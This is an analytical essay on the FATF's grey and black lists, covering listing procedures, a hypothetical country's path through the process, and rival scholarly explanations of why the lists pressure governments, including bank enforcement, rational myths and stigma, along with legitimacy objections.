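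These rules give a lot of power to the experts in the Joint Groups, who come from both FATF members and members of the regional bodies. The experts are meant to act independently of their governments, but most of them work for a government, and it is hard to know how often a finance ministry official sets aside the ministry's interests.

### Leaving the grey list, or moving to the black list

When the Joint Group finds that a country has completed its plan, the review group recommends an on-site check. A team of at least five people, most of whom have followed the country throughout, normally visits for two days. They meet a minister, officials and private firms to check whether the reforms are in place and whether the government means to keep them. If their report is good, the next plenary can remove the country. Algeria and Namibia had their on-site visits after the February 2026 plenary,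 and the FATF removed both in June (U.S. Treasury, 2026).

Six countries left the grey list in 2026.

| Country | Joined | Left | Months on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria | October 2024 | June 2026 | 20 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | October 2024 | October 2026 | 24 |
| Namibia | February 2024 | June 2026 | 28 |
| Monaco | June 2024 | October 2026 | 28 |
| Bulgaria | October 2023 | October 2026 | 36 |
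| Democratic Republic of the Congo | October 2022 | October 2026 | 48 |

The table includes only countries that have been removed from the list, so it makes the process look faster than it is. Haiti and South Sudan have been on the list since June 2021. Removal isn't always final, and Cambodia, Nicaragua, Panama and Pakistan have all been listed more than once.

A country can be moved to the black list if it refuses to commit to an action plan, or if it commits and then makes too little progress. From about a year after the commitment, the review group can find progress insufficient if the country hasn't dealt with most of the actions in its plan on time or has stopped cooperating. The FATF then calls on its members to have their banks apply enhanced due diligence. If the country still doesn't act, the FATF can call for countermeasures.

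In practice the FATF tolerates missed deadlines. By February 2026 all the deadlines in the plans of Bulgaria, Monaco and the Democratic Republic of the Congo had expired, but the FATF only encouraged them to finish, and all three left the list in October. Haiti's deadlines have also expired, and it hasn't been put on the black list. The FATF seems to care more about whether a government is still trying than about whether it meets the dates.

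A country must complete its whole action plan to leave the black list, though the FATF can suspend countermeasures before then. In September 2026 Iran reported some progress, including a framework for handling foreign requests to freeze assets. FIN-FSA's *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial supervisor, reports that the FATF told Iran it would consider suspending countermeasures if Iran ratified and implemented two UN conventions, on organised crime and terrorist financing, in line with the standard. Iran had already ratified both, but the FATF found its reservations too broad. Even with countermeasures suspended, Iran would stay on the black list until it finished the plan.

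### An invented country, 2026 to 2031

Tarvenia is an invented middle-income country that belongs to a regional body but not to the FATF. It has $14 billion in broad money and is not one of the least developed countries.

In May 2026 it agrees a timetable with its regional body. It returns the questionnaire in August and its evidence on results in November, and the assessors visit in March 2027. The regional body's plenary adopts the report in November 2027, with these ratings:

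- **Technical compliance:** 8 compliant, 18 largely compliant, 12 partially compliant and 2 non-compliant. Two of the weak ratings are on core Recommendations, 5 and 6.
- **Effectiveness:** 2 substantial, 7 moderate and 2 low.

| Test | Threshold | Tarvenia | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak technical ratings | 15 | 14 | No |
| Weak ratings on core Recommendations | 3 | 2 | No |
| Low or moderate outcomes, with at least 2 low | 9 | 9, of which 2 low | Yes |
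| Low outcomes | 6 | 2 | No |

Tarvenia's laws are just good enough, but its results are too weak. If the plenary had raised any one of the nine weak outcomes by one step, the country would have met none of the tests and gone into enhanced follow-up, with three years to improve and no risk of the grey list for now. This is why governments fight so hard over a single rating.

The size of Tarvenia's banking system also matters. Its $14 billion in broad money gives it priority, whereas $9 billion would have put it in the pool. The FATF therefore approves its Roadmap of 16 actions in February 2028, and the observation period begins.

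A year later Tarvenia has dealt with 11 of the 16. The Joint Group draws up an action plan for the other five, which include investigating terrorist financing and checking who really owns companies. The finance minister signs a commitment, and in June 2029 the FATF puts Tarvenia on the grey list, 19 months after its report. The gap was 20 months for Kuwait and 17 for Papua New Guinea.

Nothing in the plan is due in the first two plenary cycles, so Tarvenia reports in February and October 2030. By October the Joint Group rates all five items as largely addressed, and the plenary orders an on-site check. Five experts spend two days in the capital in January 2031 and are satisfied with what they find. The FATF removes Tarvenia from the list in February 2031, after 20 months. Nearly five years have passed since the country agreed its timetable.

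If Tarvenia had finished only one item by the time the review group assessed its progress, the plenary could have called for enhanced due diligence on the country's banks. Judging by Haiti's case, Tarvenia would more likely have stayed on the grey list, and the paragraph about it would have been more sternly worded.

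## The view that banks enforce the lists

The FATF asks other countries to do almost nothing about a grey-listed jurisdiction, yet finance ministers often treat a listing as an emergency. Morse attributes this to private banks. A bank in New York or Frankfurt sees the list, decides that business with the country has become riskier, and charges more for it or drops it. The country's own banks are hurt by this and press their government to pass the laws the FATF wants. She calls this "unofficial market enforcement" because no government orders the banks to do it.

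Morse set out the argument in her article *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) and then in her book. The article gives two conditions for a list to work this way. Banks must regard the organisation as a credible judge of countries' policies, and the countries must be competing for foreign money. North Korea barely competes for it, so the argument wouldn't predict much effect there.

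### From the list to the law

Morse's argument has five steps, and each could fail.

| Step | Who acts | Why | What would show that the step fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The FATF publishes a list | Member governments at the plenary | They can press a government without the political cost of sanctions | Banks learn nothing from the list that they didn't already know |
| Banks raise the country's risk score | Compliance staff at international banks | Supervisors expect them to check riskier customers harder | Scores stay the same after a listing |
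| Correspondent banks charge more, delay payments or leave | The managers who run those accounts | Extra checks use up the profit | Fees, delays and closures are no worse than in similar unlisted countries |
| Domestic banks lobby | Banks and bankers' associations in the listed country | Their foreign business costs more, and they can't get the country delisted themselves | They stay silent or oppose the reforms |
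| The government legislates | Ministers and parliament | They want to end the losses | Listed countries pass laws no sooner than others |

The last step can happen even if the third fails, because a government might change its laws out of fear of losses that never come. So Morse needs evidence about banks as well as laws.

The arrangement suits the FATF's members. As Zerden explains in his review of the book, a listed government can't lobby the FATF to stop banks from cutting anyone off, because the FATF never told them to.

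### Why a bank reacts to a list that doesn't bind it

Banks earn money by moving payments, and checking those payments takes time and staff. Without legal duties, they would probably check very little. The United States began making banks responsible for spotting dirty money with the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, and the FATF later spread similar duties around the world. Banks must check riskier customers more closely, but the rules give them a lot of discretion in deciding which customers are riskier.

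Morse argues that the FATF's list fills this gap. Banks use complicated models to score their customers' risk, and the customer's country is one of the main inputs. The list gives a clear answer for each country, is easy to put into a model, and comes from a body that uses published thresholds. It also groups moderate-risk countries with high-risk ones, so a banker sees Panama alongside Yemen and Syria. When Panama returned to the list, the credit-rating agency Moody's warned that some foreign institutions might cut back their dealings with Panamanian banks.

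The list also protects compliance officers who follow it. If an officer rates a listed country as low risk and a scandal follows, she will have to explain to supervisors why she ignored the FATF, but nobody is likely to ask her about the honest customers she turned away.

Supervisors can impose large fines for such mistakes. Morse puts fines for anti-money-laundering failures at close to $2 billion in 2021, and cites Standard Chartered, which paid $1.1 billion for money laundering and sanctions breaches. Most of that was for breaking US sanctions, mainly on Iran, so it is weak evidence of the danger of dealing with a grey-listed country. However, the British regulator's £102 million share was partly for weak checks on the foreign banks that held accounts with Standard Chartered.

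Some invented figures show how a small change in costs can lead a bank to close an account. Suppose a New York bank earns $60,000 a year from the account it keeps for a bank in Kathmandu and spends $40,000 a year on checks. It also thinks the account has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of leading to a $1.1 billion fine, an average cost of $11,000 a year. That leaves a profit of $9,000.

Then the FATF lists Nepal. The bank's staff examine more payments by hand, and the cost of checks rises to $55,000. The account now loses $6,000 a year, though the chance of a fine hasn't changed and no money has been laundered in Kathmandu. The New York bank can raise its fees by a tenth to break even, or it can close the account. If the account had earned $5 million, the extra $15,000 would hardly have mattered. So large countries would probably pay a bit more after a listing, while small ones would lose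 accounts.

Some of this reaction has been official, as in Britain before the law changed in June 2026. That change is a test of Morse's view. If British banks go on treating those countries as they did before, she is probably right that they don't need to be told, but if they relax, the legal duty explained much of their earlier behaviour.

### The decline in correspondent banking

If banks punish listed countries, some of those countries should be losing correspondent banks. The best public count of these banks comes from the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI), a group of central bankers hosted by the Bank for International Settlements in Basel. The CPMI draws on records from Swift, the network banks use to send each other payment messages. It treats a relationship as active if the banks sent or received at least one message in the period, and it counts a bank that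 serves several pairs of countries once for each pair.

The number of correspondent banking relationships worldwide fell by a fifth in the seven years to 2018, according to Global Trade Review's *Financial Stability Board reports on correspondent banking relationships' progress*. Relationships in dollars fell by 23 per cent from 2011 to 2017, compared with 15.5 per cent for all currencies, according to the Board's figures in the ABA Banking Journal, an American bankers' magazine. (The Board coordinates financial regulators for the G20.) The number and value of payments rose over the same years, so customers weren't simply sending less money.

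CPMI ended its yearly review with the data for 2022. The final figures, in CPMI (2023), show large differences between regions.

| Region | Change in active relationships, 2011–2022 | Change in dollar relationships |
|---|---|---|
| Melanesia | −62.6% | −76.0% |
| Caribbean | −52.1% | −50.7% |
| South America | −50.5% | −53.8% |
| Western Europe | −31.4% | −37.6% |
| Western Africa | −22.5% | −29.6% |
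| Middle Africa | −20.9% | −33.7% |
| Northern America | −19.4% | −19.1% |

Listing can't explain most of this. The FATF listed no country in western Europe during those years, and the region still lost almost a third of its relationships. Western and middle Africa lost less, even though Nigeria, Ghana and Angola were all on the lists for a time.

Morse herself names other causes, including Basel III, the stricter capital rules agreed after the financial crisis. *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* (Rice, von Peter and Boar, 2020) describes correspondents becoming less willing to take on new foreign banks and leaving parts of the business selectively. Another report in the ABA Banking Journal attributes the decline largely to de-risking as regulators paid closer attention to money laundering. That may well be right, but the rules against money laundering apply to a bank's business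 with every country, listed or not.

Comparing neighbouring countries is a bit fairer, though the numbers are small, and it shows no clear effect of listing. Vanuatu was on the FATF's list from 2016 to 2018. Between 2011 and 2022, the ratio of foreign banks receiving payment messages from Vanuatu to banks operating there fell by 69 per cent. The ratio fell less in Solomon Islands (50 per cent) and Fiji (43 per cent), which were not on the list. But it fell by only 35 per cent in Papua New Guinea, which was on the list from 2014 to 2016.

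The case that listing causes countries to lose their correspondent banks is strongest where very few of those banks remain. Morse says that Caribbean countries that used to have four or five international banks may now have one, and that Vanuatu and Nauru each had none for a while. According to the CPMI, the average Caribbean country exchanged payments directly with about 35 countries in 2011 and 19 in 2022. *Banked, But for How Long?*, a 2026 commentary by St. Jean, a finance adviser, describes the region's banking access as still shrinking. When one bank carries nearly all of a country's foreign payments, a small rise in that bank's costs could cut the country off, which would barely show in the world total.

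The FATF also has little control over how banks respond. It has told them to judge customers case by case, but Morse reports that banks say these clients were never very profitable and are now too risky as well. She compares this to Iran, where some companies stayed away even after governments had eased sanctions. Similarly, the FATF can't make a New York bank reopen an account if it takes Nepal off its list.

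### Bankers who ask for regulation

In Morse's account, banks in listed countries lobby for more rules, which banks don't usually do, because even a well-run bank there carries the country's bad score. Some banks in emerging economies adopted the international rules before their governments did, hoping to avoid being cut off. But they couldn't get their countries delisted without a new law. Senior politicians had often never heard of the FATF, and in many countries the bankers' association warned them.

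Morse's two main cases are the Philippines and Thailand. The FATF listed the Philippines in October 2010. Cross-border lending to the country hardly changed at first, but it fell steeply after the FATF threatened to move the Philippines to its more serious list. It also became much more expensive for Filipinos abroad to send money home. These remittances are an important part of the economy, and the remittance industry became a strong advocate of reform.

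In June 2012, days before an FATF plenary, President Benigno Aquino of the Philippines signed two laws, one of which made terrorist financing a crime. He signed a third in February 2013, and the FATF removed the country from the list that June.

This fits Morse's argument fairly well, but the threat, the fall in lending and the laws came close together, so it's hard to tell whether legislators were responding to losses or to the FATF's deadline. The case also suggests that ordinary grey-listing had little effect on the Philippines.

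The timing was similar in Thailand. The FATF put it on the grey list in February 2010 and moved it to the more serious list two years later. Thailand passed its law on terrorist financing in early 2013 and left the list in the same month as the Philippines. Zerden reports that in both countries Morse found domestic interests, including banks, mobilising behind the new legislation. But both countries passed their laws only after the FATF had threatened them with the more serious list or put them on it. The FATF told other governments to consider the risks of dealing with countries on that list, so by then the pressure on banks was no longer entirely unofficial.

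Filipino bankers lobbied again some years later. BIIA's *Philippines likely to be included in global AML watchlist* reported a warning from Cezar Consing, president of the Bankers Association of the Philippines and head of one of the country's largest banks. He said the FATF might list the country unless it tightened its rules by October, and that local banks could then be cut off from the global financial system. The FATF listed the Philippines again in June 2021 and kept it on the list until February 2025. Consing was warning about losses that hadn't happened yet, so lobbying by bankers shows that they expect foreign banks to react but doesn't quite show that foreign banks do.

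### How much sooner listed countries legislate

Morse's strongest statistical evidence comes from comparing when countries on and off the FATF's list adopted a comprehensive law against terrorist financing. Medical researchers use a similar method when they compare how many patients in each group have recovered after a given number of months.

After 60 months, almost 100 per cent of listed countries had such a law, compared with about 25 per cent of unlisted ones, even though the listed countries had started further behind. In 2009, before the present lists existed, none of the countries the FATF would later list had a strong law, while about 20 per cent of those it never listed did. Overall, Morse found that listed countries were eight times more likely to adopt one. Germany and Brazil, which weren't listed, were slower than some listed countries.

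These differences are large, and listing probably contributed to them. But the figure of almost 100 per cent partly reflects how listing works, since the FATF lists countries for lacking such laws and normally keeps them on the list until they pass them. A fairer comparison would be with countries that had equally bad ratings but narrowly avoided being listed.

Morse's comparison also does not show that banks were the reason. For that, she relies on a further finding, that the quickest countries to comply were those where cross-border banking mattered most. One would expect this if bankers were pushing for compliance, but also if finance ministers in those countries had the most to fear. She separately estimates how much foreign bank lending listed countries lose, but Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, question whether the market mechanism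 explains the lists' effect at all.

### Pressure from large states

Daniel Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, gives governments a much bigger role. In *All Politics Is Global* (2007), he argues that states with large domestic markets, mainly the United States and the members of the European Union, decide which international rules take hold. The outcome depends on whether these great powers agree with each other and whether other states agree with them.

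| | Great powers agree | Great powers disagree |
|---|---|---|
| **Other states mostly go along** | Harmonised standards, which nearly everyone follows | Rival standards, with each great power recruiting followers |
| **Other states resist** | Club standards, which the great powers write in a small body and force on the rest | Sham standards, which exist mainly on paper |

The FATF is one of his examples of a club standard. The great powers agreed among themselves, offshore centres resisted, and the powers threatened to restrict the centres' access to large markets. This account describes the blacklist of 2000 well.

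US law gave the threat some force. Section 311 of the Patriot Act, passed in October 2001, lets the Treasury name a foreign country or bank as a "primary money laundering concern". The Treasury can then order American banks to keep extra records or, at the extreme, forbid them to hold correspondent accounts for it. The Treasury used this power against Nauru in December 2002, a year after the FATF had called for countermeasures there. An order under section 311 is binding under American law, unlike the grey list.

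Morse has a good objection to the idea that the FATF simply does what Washington wants. At least eighteen official US allies have been on the grey list. American delegates, like any others, have to argue over narrow technical points and find partners. Drezner might answer that his theory is about who writes the rules and does not predict that allies will escape them. The United States can want Turkey as an ally and still want it to outlaw terrorist financing.

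The European Commission's attempt to publish a similar list in 2019 is harder to interpret. Morse takes its failure as a sign that a list needs the FATF's expertise and legitimacy. But the failure looks a lot like great-power politics, because the Commission had named Saudi Arabia and four US territories, the Saudi and US governments objected, and the EU's member states then rejected the list unanimously.

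The two accounts overlap more than their emphases suggest. In Morse's account, banks react to a list because they fear supervisors, and the supervisors they fear most are in the countries that run the FATF. The dollar increases this pressure, since a bank that loses its New York correspondent has few good substitutes. Morse's account adds that once large states have made banks afraid, they don't have to threaten each country separately.

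One could test Drezner's view against Morse's if the FATF listed a country that Washington wanted to protect. Drezner would expect American officials to reassure the banks and the damage to be small, while Morse would expect the banks to pull back anyway. But the plenary adopts its lists by consensus, so the United States can usually prevent such a listing.

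## The view that belief in the lists does the work

A warning like Cezar Consing's, that foreign banks might cut off the Philippines, could help get a law through parliament whether or not it was accurate. In a 2024 article, the American political scientists Devin Case-Ruchala and Mark Nance argue that governments generally change their laws because they expect a listing to hurt, and that the harm mostly never comes.

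A government might also comply for reasons other than money, even if foreign banks don't react to the list. Its officials may have come to agree that every respectable country should police dirty money, or they may be embarrassed to see their country on the list.

### Rational myths

Case-Ruchala and Nance call the power of the lists a "rational myth". The term comes from the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who used it in 1977 for procedures that organisations adopt because everyone takes them to be the sensible, professional way of doing things. A rational myth can be true, but few organisations test it. For example, a company might earn a certificate in environmental management without changing how its factory runs. The certificate is still useful because customers and regulators expect to see one.

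Case-Ruchala and Nance find the same pattern throughout the FATF's system. The FATF publishes lists but doesn't track what they do to the countries named. Governments pass the laws but don't make sure banks apply them. Banks endorse the rules and write procedures, but their decisions about customers change little.

They compare the lists to OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries. According to the political scientist Jeff Colgan, OPEC can't really set the world oil price, but importers and members behave as if it could, and this gives its members influence they wouldn't otherwise have.

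### How the belief survives

The people who talk about the lists have little reason to question them. A finance ministry that wants a new law can tell parliament that the country faces isolation. Consultants are paid to prepare governments for evaluations, and a bigger threat brings them more work. Newspapers cover the lists far more than the rest of the FATF's work, and readers seem to share the interest. Case-Ruchala and Nance found that three of the six most common Google searches involving the FATF were about its lists.

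The FATF encourages belief in the lists by making the process look technical. Its assessors work from a handbook of nearly 200 pages, and an official who reads it could reasonably assume that the consequences of being listed are equally well worked out.

Events also seem to confirm the belief whatever happens. If a country reforms and its banks keep their foreign accounts, the minister can credit the reforms. If the currency falls after a listing, commentators can blame the FATF, even if the cause was a bad harvest or an election.

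### What banks look at

Morse's argument depends on banks treating a country as riskier once the FATF lists it. Case-Ruchala and Nance looked for this effect in four kinds of international money flow and found no significant losses. To find out why, they recorded six interviews of about 90 minutes each, mainly with people whose companies help banks check customers.

Banks use many lists. The US Treasury, the EU, the UN and the Bank of England each have their own, covering different things, and the lists often disagree. Case-Ruchala and Nance cite a senior compliance officer whose bank had 35 pages of list titles, twelve to a page, or about 420 lists. The FATF's lists are only a few of the lists banks use.

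Banks can also buy much more detailed information from know-your-customer firms, which check clients for a fee. LexisNexis, one of the largest, advertises daily updates to more than five million profiles of people and companies. One informant showed the researchers how his software linked a house in Maryland to Yahya Jammeh, the exiled dictator of Gambia. A bank that can look up a customer in this much detail has less need to judge her by her country. Employees of these firms said their software doesn't give the FATF's lists much weight.

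Case-Ruchala and Nance also examined a questionnaire that large banks use to vet the foreign banks they hold accounts for. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of thirteen global banks, wrote it. Nine of its 107 questions mention the FATF, but none is about the lists.

The questionnaire is weaker evidence than it looks. A New York bank doesn't need to ask a bank in Kathmandu whether Nepal is on the grey list, because it can find out in a minute. Most of the people interviewed worked for companies that sell data on individual clients, so they were likely to think a list of countries crude. No data firm can tell the New York bank much about every shopkeeper who banks in Kathmandu, so the New York bank still depends on Nepal's supervisors, and the FATF is one of the better sources of information about them. Even if the bank's software gives a listing only a small weight, that could be enough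 to make the bank close an account that barely makes money.

### Emails from shell companies

Three political scientists, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, emailed firms to test how they behave. They were interested in shell companies, which do no real business but can own property and hold bank accounts. The FATF's rules are meant to ensure that someone knows who is behind each shell company.

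Findley, Nielson and Sharman started with the firms that set up such companies for a fee. In *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, they report posing as 21 invented consultants and sending 7,456 emails to 3,771 firms in 180 countries. Each consultant wanted a company and confidentiality, and the researchers varied the rest of the email at random. The table gives some of the results for firms outside the United States. "Full check" means that the firm asked for certified proof of identity.

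| Email | Number sent | No reply | Refused | Full check | Partial check | No check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender from a rich, low-corruption country | 1,118 | 44.9% | 11.1% | 18.9% | 16.5% | 8.7% |
| Same, but mentions the FATF's identity rule | 391 | 48.6% | 9.2% | 16.9% | 16.4% | 9.0% |
| Sender from a corrupt country, works in government procurement | 429 | 53.6% | 8.4% | 15.2% | 14.0% | 8.9% |
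| Sender from a country linked to terrorism, works for a charity in Saudi Arabia | 425 | 58.1% | 10.1% | 15.3% | 11.1% | 5.4% |

Mentioning the FATF made no significant difference. Firms were more cautious about the possible terrorist, but mainly by not answering.

American firms were far worse at checking identity. Only ten of the 3,021 emails in the American results led a firm to demand full proof of identity. But when the email mentioned that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS, the US tax authority) enforced the disclosure rules, the share that brought an offer with no check fell from 11.1 to 7.6 per cent. The firms seem to have worried about the IRS but ignored the FATF, which couldn't punish them.

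Untraceable companies were about three times easier to get from firms in rich countries than from firms in tax havens. Tax havens had been under the heaviest pressure from the FATF and others, so their compliance was probably more than a formality. However, BYU News, the news service of Nielson's university at the time, notes that the researchers only exchanged emails and completed no transactions, so some firms might have asked for a passport later.

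The second experiment tested banks, and this time the companies were real. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021), in *Behavioral Institutionalism*, an early draft of the study, describe the procedure:

1. They set up companies in places with different reputations. Australia and New Zealand served as the low-risk baseline, the British Virgin Islands and Seychelles stood for tax havens, Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh for corruption, and Pakistan for terrorist financing. There were also British and American companies.
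2. They collected email addresses for about 5,000 banks on Swift's list and wrote to each bank three times, three months apart.
3. Each email asked to open a business account and gave the company's recent business as more than $500,000, $3 million or $30 million. Some emails added a further line, for instance that the owner insisted on secrecy.
4. Assistants sorted the results into no reply, refusal, an offer that required the real owner's identity, and an offer that didn't.

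The banks answered 3,532 of the 15,563 emails, or 22.7 per cent. The low response rate doesn't mean the rest were screening out risky customers, because about three-quarters of the banks had also ignored a harmless enquiry the researchers sent beforehand.

Most of the companies got similar treatment, and the amount of money didn't matter. The 116 scholars the researchers surveyed in advance had predicted much larger differences. About a third of the replies that asked for identity documents didn't say the documents had to be the owner's, so an agent's passport might have been enough.

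The draft describes banks as "remarkably insensitive to risk", but the later versions are milder. The abstract published with the data, *Replication Data for: Banking Bad?*, describes banks as "moderately responsive to risk" and the effects as small. I would trust the milder wording.

The exception was the Pakistani companies, which banks ignored or refused significantly more often than the Australian and New Zealand ones. Pakistan was also the only place in the experiment that was on the grey list at the time, so the result is what Morse would predict. But Pakistan had also been home to the Taliban and al-Qaeda's leaders, and the experiment can't show whether banks would have been just as wary without the list.

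*Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) suggests that the results were weak because banks follow "organizational scripts", standard procedures that leave little room for weighing each customer. This fits the idea of ceremony, but it could also support Morse's argument. A list of countries is easy to put in a script, and the banks in the experiment tended to turn risky companies away rather than check them more closely. A bank that works like this might stop doing business with a whole country.

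The experiment also tested a different decision from the one in Morse's argument. A clerk who answers emails about new business accounts may be careless even if a senior manager in the same bank closely examines the accounts of foreign banks. So the results are strong evidence against the claim that banks carefully sort customers by risk, but weaker evidence against the claim that they pull back from listed countries.

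Stricter laws don't seem to have made much difference to the firms that sell shell companies. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, compared the first experiment with a repeat in 2020–21 and found no improvement and possibly a decline. They also quote David Lewis, then the FATF's executive secretary, saying in 2019 that the checks expected of banks had "a 100% failure rate".

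### Persuasion and stigma

Rainer Hülsse, a German political scientist, argues that the FATF first had to persuade governments that money laundering was a problem worth their effort. In the 1980s, many governments saw no separate harm in a bank taking a drug dealer's deposit, and some countries profited from such deposits. Once a government accepts that laundering is a harm in itself, and that lax rules in one country hurt others, the FATF's standard looks like the natural answer, and officials may adopt it without any threat.

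The timing of the laws supports Hülsse up to a point. In Findley and colleagues' dataset of financial rules in 61 jurisdictions from 1990 to 2015, most of the large rich countries had already tightened their rules considerably by 2000, the year of the first blacklist. Persuasion could explain this, though American pressure helped. Most offshore centres, along with Switzerland and Luxembourg, had not followed. By 2015, after years of pressure, the offshore centres had stricter laws on paper than most other places. So persuasion seems to have worked best on governments with little to lose, while the rest needed pressure.

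Sharman, who also worked on the experiments, attributes the pressure largely to the stigma of being listed. A blacklist marks a government as a bad actor, and that label alone does damage, particularly to an offshore centre, whose business depends on looking safe and respectable. A fund manager choosing between two islands may pick the unlisted one to avoid an awkward conversation with clients. One official told Sharman that the prospect of a listing concentrated policymakers' minds like "a gun to the head".

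Stigma overlaps with Morse's account when it drives away business. It is a separate explanation only when ministers dislike the label itself, as they might at a meeting where every other delegation knows about the listing.

### Threats that are never carried out

A list can coerce a government that has lost nothing, as long as the government expects banks to act on the listing. Defenders of the market view can therefore fairly say that fear of the banks is still pressure from the banks. Case-Ruchala and Nance wouldn't deny that the lists frighten governments, but they argue that banks don't generally do what the governments fear.

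The fear can be sensible even when harm is rare. Suppose a finance minister thinks a listing has a 1 in 20 chance of costing her country 2 per cent of a year's output, and will otherwise cost nothing. If annual output is $40 billion, the possible loss is $800 million and the average loss is $40 million, so she should pay for the reforms if they cost $15 million. But if she is right, 19 in 20 listed countries will lose nothing, and the average loss across all listed countries will be 0.1 per cent of output, which would be very hard to spot in the statistics.

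So a finding of no average harm doesn't prove that officials believe in a myth. Case-Ruchala and Nance accept that listing may hurt some countries and claim only that the harm isn't widespread or systematic.

A harder problem for this view is that the FATF has listed countries many times. Over a hundred governments have had a chance to learn what listing does, and central banks can see what their own banks pay for foreign accounts. If listing itself did little harm, it would be odd if none of them had noticed. One possible answer is that each government sees mainly its own case, and correspondent banks were leaving many countries anyway, so a listed country could easily blame the list for their departure.

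### Telling the two views apart

Some observations would favour one view over the other.

| What to look at | If banks do the work | If belief does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Banks' internal risk scores just after a listing | Scores for the country's banks get worse, and fees or closures follow | Scores barely move, or move without consequences |
| The order of events in a listed country | Costs rise first, and the worst-hit countries reform fastest | Governments reform before costs rise, and equally fast where costs never rise |
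| A country listed again after a painless first listing | It feels little pressure the second time | It hurries again, unless its officials have learned that the first listing cost nothing |
| Countries that hardly use foreign banks | They reform slowly | They may reform quickly if shame or conviction moves them, but not if they fear losses |
| Good evidence that listing costs little becomes widely known | Pressure continues wherever banks still react | Fear fades, and only persuasion and stigma are left |

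Examining the risk scores would be the most direct test. Banks keep them private, but their supervisors can ask to see them. A regulator in New York or London could check how the scores and fees for banks in Kuwait and Papua New Guinea changed after the FATF listed both countries in February 2026, and compare the changes with those for banks in similar unlisted countries.

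## The view that a club has no right to list outsiders

Even if regulators compared those risk scores and learned exactly why governments give in to the lists, a minister in Nepal could still ask who gave the FATF the right to judge the country.

Critics who say the FATF has no right to list outsiders can mean several things. Some are concerned about consent, because countries such as Nepal can be listed without having joined the FATF. Others care about fair procedure, and might accept a body that countries didn't choose if it judged them all by the same standard, just as exam candidates generally accept an unelected board's marks if everyone sits the same paper. Others judge by results, and might accept listing if it protected the listed countries from harm.

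| Objection | What the critic says is missing | Main replies |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders had no part in writing the rules | Consent | Regional bodies; UN and IMF endorsement |
| The FATF goes easy on its members | Fair procedure | Published criteria |
| Governments bargain over the lists | Fair procedure | Published action plans; decisions by consensus |
| Listing hurts people who did nothing wrong | Good results | Exemptions for aid and remittances; a cleaner system for everyone |

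Pointing to the FATF's published thresholds does not answer a complaint about consent. The thresholds bear on whether the FATF judges countries fairly, and an exam board can mark fairly without anyone having asked it to set the exam.

### Rules that outsiders did not write

Since the first blacklist, governments outside the FATF have objected that it acts without their consent. They say a group of 40 members writes rules for more than 200 jurisdictions and also decides who has broken them.

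In the early years one government could do nearly all the jobs. The United States helped write the standard, coached outsiders to meet it, and told its banks when they had. After the FATF found that the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, Liechtenstein and Panama had reformed, the US Treasury's anti-money-laundering office, FinCEN, told American banks that the four now generally met international standards. FinCEN had also given the four technical help, according to U.S. Treasury's *The Department Of Treasury Responds to FATF Money Laundering Report*.

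The FATF's defenders answer that these governments signed up to both the standard and the regional bodies. Many probably wanted the help with investigations that came with joining. But staying out of the regional bodies is itself a ground for review, so signing up doesn't prove that a government agreed freely.

The endorsements from the UN Security Council and the IMF are a better answer. Nearly every state belongs to the UN and the IMF, and accepted how they make decisions when it joined. But the endorsements support some Recommendations better than others. An assessor who checks whether a country freezes the assets of people on UN sanctions lists is checking a duty the country already had. No such UN duty requires a country to supervise its estate agents, so that rule rests on little more than the FATF's own authority and the Council's non-binding encouragement. Votes on the IMF's board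 depend largely on the size of members' economies, so the rich states that made up most of the FATF had a large say there too.

The FATF has asked more of Iran than Iran agreed to. Iran attached reservations to the two UN conventions that the FATF wants it to carry out, formally stating that it doesn't accept certain parts. Treaty law generally allows reservations unless they defeat the treaty's purpose, and the other parties can object to them. The FATF may be right that Iran's reservations are too broad, but it is not a party to either convention.

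The guest scheme gives outsiders a hearing. ANI, an Indian news agency, reports that it is meant to bring perspectives from different regions into the FATF's work. At the 2026 rate of two or three guests a plenary, giving every jurisdiction outside the FATF one turn would take roughly two decades, and the members would still make the decisions. The scheme improves the procedure a little but doesn't amount to consent.

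Some defenders of listing might do better not to rely on consent at all. The British Foreign Office publishes advice on which countries are dangerous to visit, and nobody thinks it needs their permission. By the same reasoning, the FATF can publish its opinion of Nepal's laws and let banks decide how to respond. Governments can also decide which foreign banks their own banks may deal with, which covers much of what the FATF asks for against North Korea.

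This is a strong argument, especially for the grey list, which asks other countries to do so little. But the FATF does more than publish an opinion. It draws up a list of reforms, sets deadlines and sends a team to check, and its members run most of the world's big financial centres. A hotel owner who loses British guests to a travel warning can look for German ones, but a listed country has no alternative body to turn to. So the consent objection depends on whether pressure this heavy amounts to making rules for outsiders.

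Giving every jurisdiction a say would also have had a drawback. In the 1990s, the Seychelles was trying to attract dirty money. With a seat at the plenary, it could have held up any rule against bank secrecy, and concessions made to win its consent would have hurt fraud victims in other countries.

### Members and outsiders on the lists

None of the 21 jurisdictions on the two lists after October 2026 is among the members named on the website of FATF (2026), and neither is any of the 25 on the February 2026 lists, as reproduced by Prabhu Bank (2026), a bank in Nepal. So the FATF was listing about one in eight of the jurisdictions outside it and none of its own 38 member countries and territories.

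Membership has never guaranteed that a country will avoid listing. Greece, a member, was among the first countries on the current lists in 2010. Differences in ratings also explain part of the gap between members and outsiders. Members are mostly rich, and many have been reviewing each other since the 1990s. The least developed countries get low ratings partly because police, prosecutors and accountants cost money. The FATF can therefore apply the same thresholds to everyone and still list mostly poorer countries. Critics can fairly call that result unequal, but it isn't favouritism.

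Russia and the United States are better tests of favouritism, because in both cases the other members had something serious to overlook.

The FATF suspended Russia in 2023 but has not put it on either list. Since February 2024, it has been harder to explain this by saying that the war had nothing to do with money laundering rules. That month the FATF noted its concern about Russia's growing financial connections with North Korea, according to the U.S. Treasury's *FATF Advances Work to Combat Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing* (2024). The FATF asks all countries to cut such connections, and any delegation could have nominated Russia for review as a serious risk.

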